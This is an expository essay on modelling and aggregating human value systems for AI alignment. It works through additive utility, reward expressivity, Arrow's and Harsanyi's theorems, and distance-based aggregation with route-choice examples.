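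An additive formula can still use curved functions of time and fuel. To make it a weighted sum of minutes and litres, we need one more condition, that adding the same amounts of time and fuel to both routes never changes which one is better. Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, this condition gives fixed weights, which are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number. It also lets a planner ignore any stretch of road that two routes share. But it does not hold for anyone who would accept ten more minutes on a short trip and not at the end of a long one.

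The traveller's weighted sum therefore relies on this last result, and neither ordinal nor expected utility is enough to justify it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues justify it differently. Their 2025 paper adopts it to keep the formulas simple and interpretable, and the later paper on agents calls the assumption strict because it limits the value systems people can hold. These are reasonable engineering grounds. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) notes that an additive form needs only one simple function and one constant per attribute. With ten values on five-point scales, that means 60 numbers instead of one for each of nearly ten million combinations. But this convenience is not evidence that anyone's values have an additive form. Researchers could test that by asking people for the same trade-off at several levels of comfort and trip length.

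Uncertainty adds yet another condition. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of a journey that is fast and uses little fuel, or one that is slow and uses a lot
- an even chance of a journey that is fast and uses a lot of fuel, or one that is slow and uses little

Each value has the same odds in both gambles, so an additive utility gives them the same average. A traveller who wants above all to avoid a journey that is bad in every way would prefer the second gamble. A person can have an additive utility only if they are indifferent between the two gambles in every such pair, a condition called additive independence. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives a similar example in which health and wealth fail this condition. A traveller's values can therefore add up when the conditions on each road are known, but not when traffic is uncertain.

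### Why weights need units

Suppose an engineer measures efficiency in units one-tenth the size, so every efficiency score becomes ten times larger. The roads and the traveller have not changed. If the engineer keeps the weights at (2, 1), however, the recommendation does change:

| Efficiency scores | Weights | City centre | Motorway | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (2, 1) | −5.6 | −5.4 | motorway |
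| ten times larger | (2, 1) | −38.0 | −43.2 | city centre |
| ten times larger | (0.2, 1) | −5.6 | −5.4 | motorway |

Dividing the efficiency weight by ten restores the original scores. The weight is an exchange rate between a unit of efficiency and a unit of sustainability, so it has to change when either unit does, even if the traveller cares about efficiency as much as before. For this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that people should interpret these formulas with care. A survey question about whether efficiency is "twice as important" as sustainability mentions no units, so the answer doesn't determine any weights.

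A common remedy is to put every value on a scale from 0 to 1. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) uses such scales in its methods for inferring additive formulas from people's rankings. A weight is then the number of points an option gains when it goes from the worst level of a value to the best. The weight is meaningful only if people know what those levels are, and it must change if the levels change.

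The route example shows what happens otherwise. With only two routes, the city has the best efficiency and the worst sustainability, and the motorway has the reverse. Weights of 2 and 1 on the new scales give the city 2 points and the motorway 1. Adding a scenic road that scores −3.8 on efficiency and −1.6 on sustainability raises the motorway's efficiency from 0 to 0.85, because the scenic road is so slow that the other two look almost equally fast. The city still has 2 points, but the motorway now has 2.7 and the scenic road 0.5, so adding a road that the planner would never recommend has reversed its choice between the other two.

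Researchers can settle the units within one person's value system by fixing the scales in advance and asking about concrete exchanges, such as how many extra minutes a litre of fuel is worth. Comparing how much two people care is a separate problem, which arises when researchers combine those people's value systems.

### Priorities and thresholds

Some people would refuse to name an exchange rate, because one of their values comes first. Strict priority violates the continuity axiom. Suppose a traveller puts time first, and so ranks 20 minutes and 2 litres (A) above 20 minutes and 3 litres (B), and B above 30 minutes and 2 litres (C). A gamble between A and C with any chance of C has a longer average time than B, so it is worse. With no chance of C, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues cite Melvin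 Hausner, who dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, which people compare in order of priority instead of adding up.

Few travellers would burn a tank of fuel to save one second. A more plausible rule ignores time differences of less than a minute and chooses by fuel instead, but it has a worse problem, because it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three routes take 20, 20.7 and 21.4 minutes and use 4, 3 and 2 litres. The second beats the first, because their times are within a minute and it uses less fuel. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because it is 1.4 minutes faster. Not even ordinal utility can represent this ranking.

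Thresholds can also conflict with independence. Suppose a city wants its vehicles to travel as fast as possible, provided that their average sustainability score is no worse than −1.5. The motorway (−1.2) satisfies this limit and the city route (−2.0) does not, so the motorway is better. Now mix each route equally with an electric bus that scores −3.0 on efficiency and −0.4 on sustainability:

| Mixture | Average efficiency | Average sustainability |
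|---|---|---|
| motorway and bus | −2.55 | −0.8 |
| city route and bus | −2.40 | −1.2 |

Both mixtures satisfy the limit, and the one with the city route is faster, so the preference reverses. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

An engineer could replace the limit with a large penalty for every journey that uses too much fuel. This would satisfy the axioms, but it is a different rule, because clean journeys could no longer make up for dirty ones. People may want to allow such trade-offs between journeys. Tzeng and Dignum suggest that people need not follow their core values in every action, as long as they do so over a long period. An annual fuel budget is not obviously irrational, so the problem here seems to be the formula rather than the city.

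### Options that people cannot rank

All the formulas so far, including strict priority, assume completeness. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom.

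Someone who prefers neither option need not be indifferent between them. Philosophers defend this claim with the small-improvement argument. Suppose wages in the second country rise by ten euros a month, making moving slightly better than before. If the two options had been equally good, moving would now be better than staying. But most people in this position would still be undecided. For them, the options were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, they had no complete ranking.

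One reply is that the person doesn't know how the options compare. Two jars of sweets either contain the same number or one contains more, but if you can't tell which, adding one sweet to the first jar won't help. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), responds with cases where ignorance is less plausible, such as which of two drinks tastes better to the person drinking them. She concludes that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that "better" is vague, so it can be indeterminate whether it applies.

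The small-improvement argument works well against indifference, but it doesn't establish which of these explanations is right. The difference matters for an AI adviser because someone who is ignorant needs more information, while someone whose values leave the question open has to decide. The experimental evidence doesn't settle it either. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Cettolin and Riedl's work as evidence that incomplete preferences exist.

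Incomplete preferences can still have a numerical form. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They prove that such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions *U*. A person ranks gamble *A* at least as high as gamble *B* exactly when

E[*u*(*A*)] ≥ E[*u*(*B*)] for every *u* in *U*,

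where E is the average. The set is essentially unique once it includes all the weighted averages of its members.

Suppose a traveller's values allow any ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight from 1.5 to 2.5. As with the two careful interviews imagined earlier, these ratios give the same ranking for the original journey but not for the second. There the ranking changes at a ratio of about 1.67, which is within the range, so the traveller has no ranking of the two routes. If the motorway's advantage on sustainability grows from 0.5 to 0.52, the ranking changes at about 1.73, and the traveller still has none. As in the small-improvement argument, the improved motorway is better than the original one at every allowed ratio, but it is still not better than the city route.

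Learning such a set requires different data from forced choices between two options, which don't distinguish someone who cannot rank the options from someone who is indifferent. Researchers would need to let people answer "I can't say", or slightly improve one option and see whether that settles the choice.

An older argument for completeness is that people without it can lose out. Suppose our traveller books the improved motorway, swaps it for the city route, then swaps that for the original motorway. Neither swap is for a worse option, but the traveller ends up with a worse route than the one they booked. They can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that rational agents do not have to maximise a single utility function. But the traveller's rule requires remembering earlier choices, and reward functions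 usually do not depend on those.

### Goals that a sum of rewards cannot express

Reinforcement learning relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the average total of a numerical reward. The standard form is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and sometimes what happens next, not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed this way. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the situation includes only the current position.

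A similar case involves fairness. Suppose a delivery driver crosses town every morning and evening, through either the north or the south neighbourhood, and wants to share the noise fairly by using each neighbourhood once a day. Let *m*<sub>N</sub> and *m*<sub>S</sub> be the morning rewards and *e*<sub>N</sub> and *e*<sub>S</sub> the evening ones. The two fair days earn *m*<sub>N</sub> + *e*<sub>S</sub> and *m*<sub>S</sub> + *e*<sub>N</sub>. The two unfair days earn *m*<sub>N</sub> + *e*<sub>N</sub> and *m*<sub>S</sub> + *e*<sub>S</sub>. Both fair days should earn more than either unfair day, but no rewards can achieve this because both pairs of days have the same total.

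If the driver alternates between the two fair patterns, half the evening journeys go through each neighbourhood. An observer who used inverse reinforcement learning without keeping track of the morning journeys could easily conclude, wrongly, that the driver doesn't care which neighbourhood suffers the noise.

The remedy is to include the morning's route in the description of the evening, so that the reward can depend on it. This works whenever designers know which parts of the past matter. In small random environments with four situations and three actions, Abel and colleagues found that rewards without extra memory usually failed for some of the randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviour. Failures were more common when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But a goal may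 have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, so a reward learned in one environment may fail in another.

Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions. A person's preferences over histories must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal *γ*-indifference. Suppose the same step *t* comes before two histories, *A* and *B*. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires

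*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

where *γ*(*t*) is between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward *r* exists for which

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The reward is unique except for its unit. The delivery driver violates the fifth axiom because the south is better in the evening after a morning in the north, and the north is better after a morning in the south. A commuter who wants predictable journey times also violates it, because they would want a slow second leg after a fast first one.

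Under these conditions, the discount *γ* can differ from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that simply adding up the rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity, and warns that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results when people's preferences don't satisfy it. Designers can always construct a reward for a single fixed policy by giving +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But this reward is of little use as a value system because it doesn't show which deviations would be worse.

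Extra memory solves the problem for the driver and the commuter, but it doesn't turn an incomplete ranking into a complete one or a strict priority into an exchange rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that a reward function can't encode goals that involve incomparability or incommensurability.

### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. A preference is a thin concept because it records that one option is better but not why. A representation theorem can therefore give identical numbers to a driver who prefers the motorway to save fuel and to the driver described earlier, who prefers it because no children cross it.

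A richer utility function would not solve this. A function that depends on whole sequences of events can express almost anything, but choices then reveal very little, because it could fit any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's account of a driver who values each action for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that every representation of preferences has this tension, and that rewards and utilities are useful partly because they are compact.

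*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the critique and adds that methods for fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as uniform and static, even in frameworks designed for pluralism. The argument from thinness is a convincing criticism of using preferences as data, since it explains why a formula that fits old choices may fail on new ones. Whether preferences should have any authority over an AI is a separate question.

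This criticism applies less to explicit value systems than to the single score in RLHF, because a grounding function identifies fuel or safety as the reason for a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this an improvement but not enough, because concepts such as helpfulness are more than observable features. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do. That is a good objection to simple groundings like litres of fuel. But a grounding function can be any computation, including one that estimates someone's goals, so the more serious objection is that a weighted sum always assumes an exchange rate between values.

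### Richer forms, and what nobody has proved about them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. First, a separate function for each value evaluates the options. A second procedure combines these evaluations where possible, leaving gaps elsewhere, and a third chooses an action. For the traveller, the first stage would produce the times and fuel figures, and the second would produce the range of ratios from 1.5 to 2.5. The third would choose the motorway for the original journey and might prompt the traveller for input on the second journey. The model keeps the values distinct and can include the reasons behind a trade-off.

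The model has no representation theorem of its own. Nobody has shown which patterns of choice it excludes, or how far choices determine each stage. The way people combine their values may depend on the context, so some version of the model could probably fit almost any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal the structure of people's concepts, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing meaning.

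Osman and d'Inverno represent values as taxonomies instead. A general concept such as fairness branches into more specific ones, and these end in properties that a computer can check. Each item has an importance from −1 to 1. In their example, a mutual-aid community satisfies one property to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and another to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is

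(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

A taxonomy shows what a community means by a value, and different communities can change the importance of each branch, as the two uHelp groups needed to. Osman and d'Inverno also justify part of the arithmetic. They argue that the importance of a general concept should not depend on the order of its branches, should equal the importance of the branches when they are all equally important, and should not fall when a branch becomes more important. These properties make the result some kind of average. But they apply to numbers that people have already supplied, and Osman and d'Inverno have no theorem like Debreu's to link those numbers to a ranking that anybody holds.

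The final score therefore depends on choices that the taxonomy does not justify. The formula scores the second property, an equal division of work, by comparing the actual inequality with a tolerance that designers pick. An inequality of 0.1 scores 0.9 if the tolerance is 1, but 0.5 if the tolerance is 0.2, which lowers the community's alignment from 0.475 to 0.375. The formula also divides by the number of properties instead of their total importance, so if the community added a third property with importance 0.1 and satisfied it completely, its alignment would fall from 0.475 to 0.35.

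Written rules avoid some of this arithmetic. Tzeng and Dignum observe that rules are transparent and give consistent results, but that designers have to foresee every condition and decide in advance which value takes priority in each conflict. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe desired behaviour in ordinary language. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that such text is also thin, meaning that it doesn't clearly define what a value is or how values are structured. One of the "thick models of value" it proposes represents a value by what a person attends to when choosing. A driver's concern for children would then appear as attention to crossings and schools, which the driver could apply to unfamiliar roads.

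This would help in the cases where preferences generalise badly. However, a list of things to notice does not determine what to do when they conflict, and no theorem establishes when such a list would produce a ranking or how far that ranking would be unique. Researchers could still test uniqueness by giving several people, or several AI systems, the same description of a driver's values and asking each to rank the same unfamiliar routes. If the rankings differed widely, the description would not have captured the driver's value system, however well it explained the driver's reasons.

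## Combining many value systems into one

Suppose three travellers share a car and need one route. They agree about how long each road takes and how much fuel it uses, but they weigh efficiency and sustainability differently. Ana gives efficiency a weight of 0.5, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 1, with the remainder going to sustainability. If *w* is the weight on efficiency, the city route scores −2.0 + 0.2*w* and the motorway scores −1.2 − 0.9*w*. The city route scores higher only when *w* is above 8/11, or about 0.727, so Ana and Ben prefer the motorway and Cleo prefers the city route.

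If the travellers vote, the motorway wins by two to one. There is a good argument for voting when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and always responds to a changed vote in the direction of the change. Majority voting runs into problems when there are three or more options.

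### Arrow's theorem

Imagine three other travellers who are choosing between three roads. One cares only about efficiency, one only about sustainability and one only about comfort. A higher score is better:

| Road | Efficiency | Sustainability | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Motorway | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Coast | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three travellers prefer the city to the motorway, two prefer the motorway to the coast, and two prefer the coast to the city. The majority's ranking is therefore circular, even though each traveller's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

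In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule avoids such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a weak order, so it never goes round in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
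- **Non-dictatorship.** Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Non-dictatorship is hard to reject for a value system that is supposed to represent a society, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues include social ordering in their definition of a value system. Unrestricted domain is easier to reject. When people share a grounding and weigh only two values, those who prefer one road to another all lie on the same side of some threshold, like the one at 0.727. Ben is in the middle, so he is always on the majority's side. Majority voting therefore ranks any number of roads exactly as he does, and no circle can arise. The problem returns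 with three values, because with the scores in the table, some set of weights produces each of the six possible strict rankings of the three roads, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Independence is the least plausible condition for value systems. Suppose the travellers use the average weight, which is 0.7 and favours the motorway, and Ben then raises his weight from 0.6 to 0.7. The average rises to 0.733 and the city wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which road is better. This violates independence. Yet it seems reasonable for the result to change, because Ben's preference for the motorway has shrunk from 0.14 points to 0.03, and a rule based on the strength of people's preferences should reflect that.

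Arrow's rules use only rankings and ignore the strength of preferences, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists then read his theorem as a disturbing paradox, which discouraged many of them from working on social welfare at all. Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings alone contain too little information to judge what is good for a society.

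### What can be compared between people

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later work, Sen classified the information that a rule for combining people's values might use. He asked which changes to people's utility numbers would make no difference. For example, if changing the unit separately for each person makes no difference, then the numbers carry no information about who gains more.

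| What the numbers tell us | Changes that make no difference | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | any increasing change, separately for each person | Arrow's impossibility |
| Also the relative size of each person's own gains | a new zero point and unit for each person | still Arrow's impossibility |
| Who is worse off than whom | the same increasing change for everyone | choosing what is best for the worst-off person |
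| Who gains more than whom | a new zero point for each person, but one shared unit | adding up gains and losses |
| Both who is worse off and who gains more | one shared zero point and unit | either rule, or a mixture |

Measuring each person more precisely therefore doesn't help unless it also supports comparisons between people. The result also depends on the kind of comparison. If Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's scores are fully comparable, the motorway has the higher total, by 0.09 points. But the worst score under the motorway is Cleo's −2.1, and the worst under the city is Ana's −1.9, so protecting the worst-off person means choosing the city.

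Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, suggest that research on value alignment could benefit from Sen's extension of Arrow's framework. Such research often makes comparisons between people implicitly. For instance, making everyone's weights add up to one assumes that everyone has the same total concern to divide between the values. If the choice matters twice as much to Cleo as to the others, her loss from taking the motorway is 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the city has the higher total.

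Another way to put people on the same scale is to rescale each person's scores so that their best and worst options are exactly one point apart. With only two roads to choose from, adding up these scores is the same as taking a simple vote. If Ana and Ben both moved to 0.7, a vote would still favour the motorway, but adding up scores based on weights that sum to one would favour the city. We can't tell from the three people's rankings which scale is right.

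As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out, a shared grounding makes value systems easier to compare. With one, a researcher can say that Cleo puts more relative weight on efficiency than Ana does, but not whether either of them cares much about the journey.

Bradley–Terry scores have a size as well as an order, but the size depends partly on how consistently a person chooses, so it isn't a reliable measure of how strongly they hold their values. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit such a model to each participant's choices and then add up the results across people. A careful participant who answers consistently will get larger scores than a tired one with the same values, so the sum will give the careful participant more weight. This could matter a good deal in their data on kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, where participants differed mostly in the size, not the direction, of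 their estimated preferences.

We make some comparisons between people with confidence. For example, ten minutes matter more to someone on the way to hospital than to someone on the way to the beach. But we base that judgement on what we know about their circumstances, and a developer who wants to add up value systems needs evidence about people's circumstances as well as their choices.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

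John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. He added one condition to link them, called Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility *W* must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant:

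*W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>.

The proof first uses Pareto indifference. Two gambles that give everyone the same utilities must have the same *W*, so *W* depends only on the list of individual utilities. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two options has a utility halfway between theirs, for each person and for the group. So *W* must change linearly with the individual utilities. An extra unit of Ana's utility always adds the same amount to *W*, however well off she or the others already are, and this amount is her weight.

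The theorem does not determine the weights. Pareto indifference allows negative weights, but we can choose positive ones if the group also prefers every option that benefits someone and harms nobody. The size of the weights depends on the units of the individual utilities, just as the weight on a value depends on the units in which the grounding measures it. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how Ana's unit compares with Ben's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by describing an impartial observer who imagines having the same chance of being any member of society, but this observer still has to compare the lives they might lead.

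When people share a grounding and each has a weighted sum of values, the theorem implies that adding up their utilities gives another weighted sum of the same values, whose weights are averages of the individual weights. If our three travellers count equally, efficiency gets a weight of 0.7 and the motorway ranks first.

Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi has not shown that society should add up people's welfare, because his utilities describe which gambles people accept, and welfare may be something else. Suppose two people can have welfare levels of 4 and 4, or of 9 and 0, and each dislikes risk and so judges gambles by the average square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's sum is then 2 + 2 = 4 in the equal case and 3 + 0 = 3 in the unequal one, so the group prefers the equal case even though its total welfare is lower (8 instead of 9). The theorem is still true, but the rule it supports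 differs from the utilitarian rule of maximizing total welfare.

Some philosophers reply that Sen and Weymark have no independent scale of welfare to appeal to. John Broome has argued that we can give meaning to amounts of good by how goods weigh against each other under risk. Hilary Greaves (2017) argues that the word "well-being" never referred to one exact quantity, so Harsanyi's utilities are as good a way as any of making it precise. This reply is persuasive about one person's welfare, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing two people's welfare. Sen and Weymark's objection may also matter less for building a value system, because a developer who wants to respect people's own attitudes to risk can use Harsanyi's sum without claiming that it measures welfare.

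In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that the group's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose a city has to send night lorries through either the north or the south of town, and both options are equally bad. Many people would find it fairer to toss a coin than to just choose the north. But a weighted sum gives the coin toss the same score as either fixed choice, as the axiom requires. The city could count having had a fair chance as part of the outcome, but then the grounding needs to include it.

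### Choosing the value system closest to everyone's

Researchers who combine value systems in AI have mostly taken another approach. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. For a single weight, their method chooses the *w* that minimises

(*c*<sub>1</sub>|*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*|<sup>*p*</sup> + … + *c*<sub>n</sub>|*w*<sub>n</sub> − *w*|<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

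where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight that person *i* prefers and *c*<sub>i</sub> is that person's influence. The number *p*, which is at least 1, controls how much a large disagreement matters compared with several small ones. When *p* is infinite, only the largest disagreement counts.

With equal influence, the three travellers get these results:

| *p* | What the rule does | Efficiency weight | Route |
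|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the median | 0.60 | motorway |
| 2 | takes the mean | 0.70 | motorway |
| ∞ | takes the midpoint of the two extremes | 0.75 | city |

At *p* = 1, the result stays at Ben's 0.6, because moving it towards Cleo would bring it closer to one person and further from two. At *p* = ∞, the result is midway between Ana and Cleo, and Ben's value doesn't affect it. The recommendation switches from the motorway to the city when *p* passes about 2.7.

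The choice of *p* also changed the result when Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its citizens who consider religion important. With countries weighted by population, the combined preference for religiosity rose from 0.444 at *p* = 1, which favours permissiveness, to 0.580 at *p* = ∞, which favours religiosity. The combined judgement of adoption by homosexual couples also changed from slightly positive to negative.

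The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. The other 32 countries don't affect it, and neither does any country's population, because the influence weights drop out of the formula when *p* is infinite. Lera-Leri and colleagues sensibly present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about European values. For these data, *p* = 2 with population weights would have been easiest to interpret, since it would give the share of all people in the 34 countries who consider religion important.

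They call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. These labels can mislead because the method measures how far a value system is from people's own, not how well off anyone is. Adding up utilities leads to the mean, as Harsanyi's theorem showed, so when people share a grounding, the rule that is utilitarian in the usual sense is *p* = 2. The rules for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 can favour different roads. When Ben's weight is 0.7, the median (*p* = 1) favours the motorway, but the city has slightly higher total utility.

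Setting *p* = ∞ helps the person with the most unusual values, who is not necessarily the worst off. That person could be a billionaire who cares only about arriving quickly.

### What could justify a choice of *p*

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice to decision-makers and give them a way to see which values of *p* lean towards the utilitarian or egalitarian result. But in the population-weighted survey data, the same value, *p* = 2.5, leaned towards the egalitarian result when the method combined people's judgements of actions and towards the utilitarian one when it combined their priorities. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) tries to avoid the choice by balancing several values of *p* at once, though somebody still has to decide what counts as balanced. It reports that earlier attempts to balance several values were heavily biased towards *p* = 1.

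Abia Alonso and colleagues give advice on choosing *p* for participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money. They suggest *p* = 1 when participation is high and representative, *p* = ∞ when a minority needs special care, and a value in between when poorer residents are less likely to take part. Their example for *p* = ∞ is replacing stairs with ramps, which matters a great deal to a few people and little to everyone else.

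The concern for minorities is right, but *p* seems to be the wrong tool for addressing it. People who use wheelchairs may urgently need ramps but have quite ordinary values, and then a rule that favours unusual values does nothing for them. A city can correct for low turnout among poorer residents by giving more influence to the poorer residents who do take part. A higher *p* would help poorer residents only if their values were far from everyone else's, and it would also help rich residents with extreme views.

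A better justification would start from what the distances are supposed to mean. If everybody's answer is an imperfect estimate of one correct value system, the choice of *p* is a statistical question. The mean is the most likely truth when errors follow a bell curve, the median does well when a few people are wildly wrong, and the midpoint makes sense only if errors have a hard limit and are equally likely anywhere within it. If the aim is to maximise total utility, *p* should be 2, provided that people's weights are on a comparable scale. If each distance measures the strength of someone's complaint about the result, minimising the largest complaint is a reasonable principle. But Cleo's complaint should then depend on how much the decision harms her, which the difference between two weights doesn't measure.

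On this last point, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose minimal decision divergence, which measures distance by how often the combined value system leads to different decisions from a person's own. For the journey in our example, choosing the motorway goes against one person's decision and choosing the city goes against two people's. Every finite *p* then gives the motorway, and *p* = ∞ gives a tie. The choice of *p* therefore matters less, but this measure again ignores how much each person cares.

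Developers can also protect people directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a rule that maximises total utility without letting any person's utility fall below a chosen floor, such as what that person would get if the AI picked its answers at random. The rule gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The researchers tested it on the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Maximising total utility without a floor left some people worse off than random answers would have. Raising the floor removed this harm but lowered the average utility. A floor is easier to defend in public than a value of *p*, because people can understand what it guarantees.

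### When the reasons and the decision come apart

So far, the combined value system has been a single weight. When people's groundings also differ, combining groundings and weights separately can produce strange results.

Suppose a council will close a road to cars only if this would reduce pollution and the buses could carry the displaced drivers. Its three members disagree:

| | Reduces pollution? | Buses can cope? | Close the road? |
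|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority can accept each reason for closing a road while a majority also opposes closing it, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When issues are connected in this way, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group opinions if it accepts all consistent sets of individual opinions, treats people alike and applies the same rule to every issue.

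The council must either vote on the reasons and accept the decision that follows from them, or vote on the decision alone. Developers face the same choice. Learning an explicit value system is like voting on the reasons, while asking people only which of two answers they prefer is like voting on the decision. Voting on the reasons gives the council a position it can explain, but may lead to a decision that most members oppose.

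In fact, it may be a decision that every one of them opposes. Suppose two drivers both prefer the city road. Dev cares mostly about time, and thinks that the city road is a little faster but uses much more fuel. Eva cares mostly about fuel, and thinks that it saves a little fuel but is much slower. The figures show how much better or worse than the motorway each thinks the city road is:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weights | City's overall advantage |
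|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | +0.5 | −1.0 | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.35 |
| Eva | −1.0 | +0.5 | (0.1, 0.9) | +0.35 |
| Averages | −0.25 | −0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues also combine judgements and priorities in separate steps. For two people, the method gives these averages at both *p* = 2 and *p* = ∞. The combined value system violates weak Pareto because it ranks the motorway above the city, although both drivers prefer the city.

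Whether that is a mistake depends on what the drivers disagree about. Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people agree on a decision only because their differences in belief and in value cancel out. He argued that such agreement deserves less respect than agreement for shared reasons. Dev and Eva can't both be right about the roads. If the averages are accurate, the city is worse in both respects, and overruling them gives them the motorway, which each would choose after learning the facts.

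But some groundings express interpretations rather than factual beliefs, like the two meanings of security in the gun debate. If people on both sides of such a debate supported the same policy for opposite reasons, new facts might not change either side's mind, and overruling them would be much harder to justify. Developers who combine groundings should therefore find out whether people disagree about facts or meanings. Where they disagree about facts, checking the facts is better than averaging people's beliefs.

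### Several value systems instead of one

When people differ widely, a compromise may represent nobody. In the route example, neither 0.7 nor 0.75 is close to what any of the three travellers thinks. An alternative is to sort people into groups and learn a value system for each, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with Swiss train passengers.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' later work on societies includes two measures for choosing the number of groups. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which people agree with their own group's value system. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups' value systems disagree. Adding groups usually improves representativeness, but eventually two groups become nearly the same and conciseness falls. The method looks for a low ratio of unrepresented preferences to conciseness.

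*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets each person limit how far an agreement may depart from their own value system. Each person is represented by a software agent, which connects to agents with similar value systems and gradually adjusts towards them. It breaks any connection that would take it past the person's limit. If our travellers' limit were 0.1, Ana and Ben could agree on 0.55 and Cleo would be left on her own. In tests on data from a public consultation and the European Values Study, people's utilities were substantially higher than with existing methods. Utility here means closeness to a person's own value system, so some improvement was almost inevitable once the method could produce more than one agreement.

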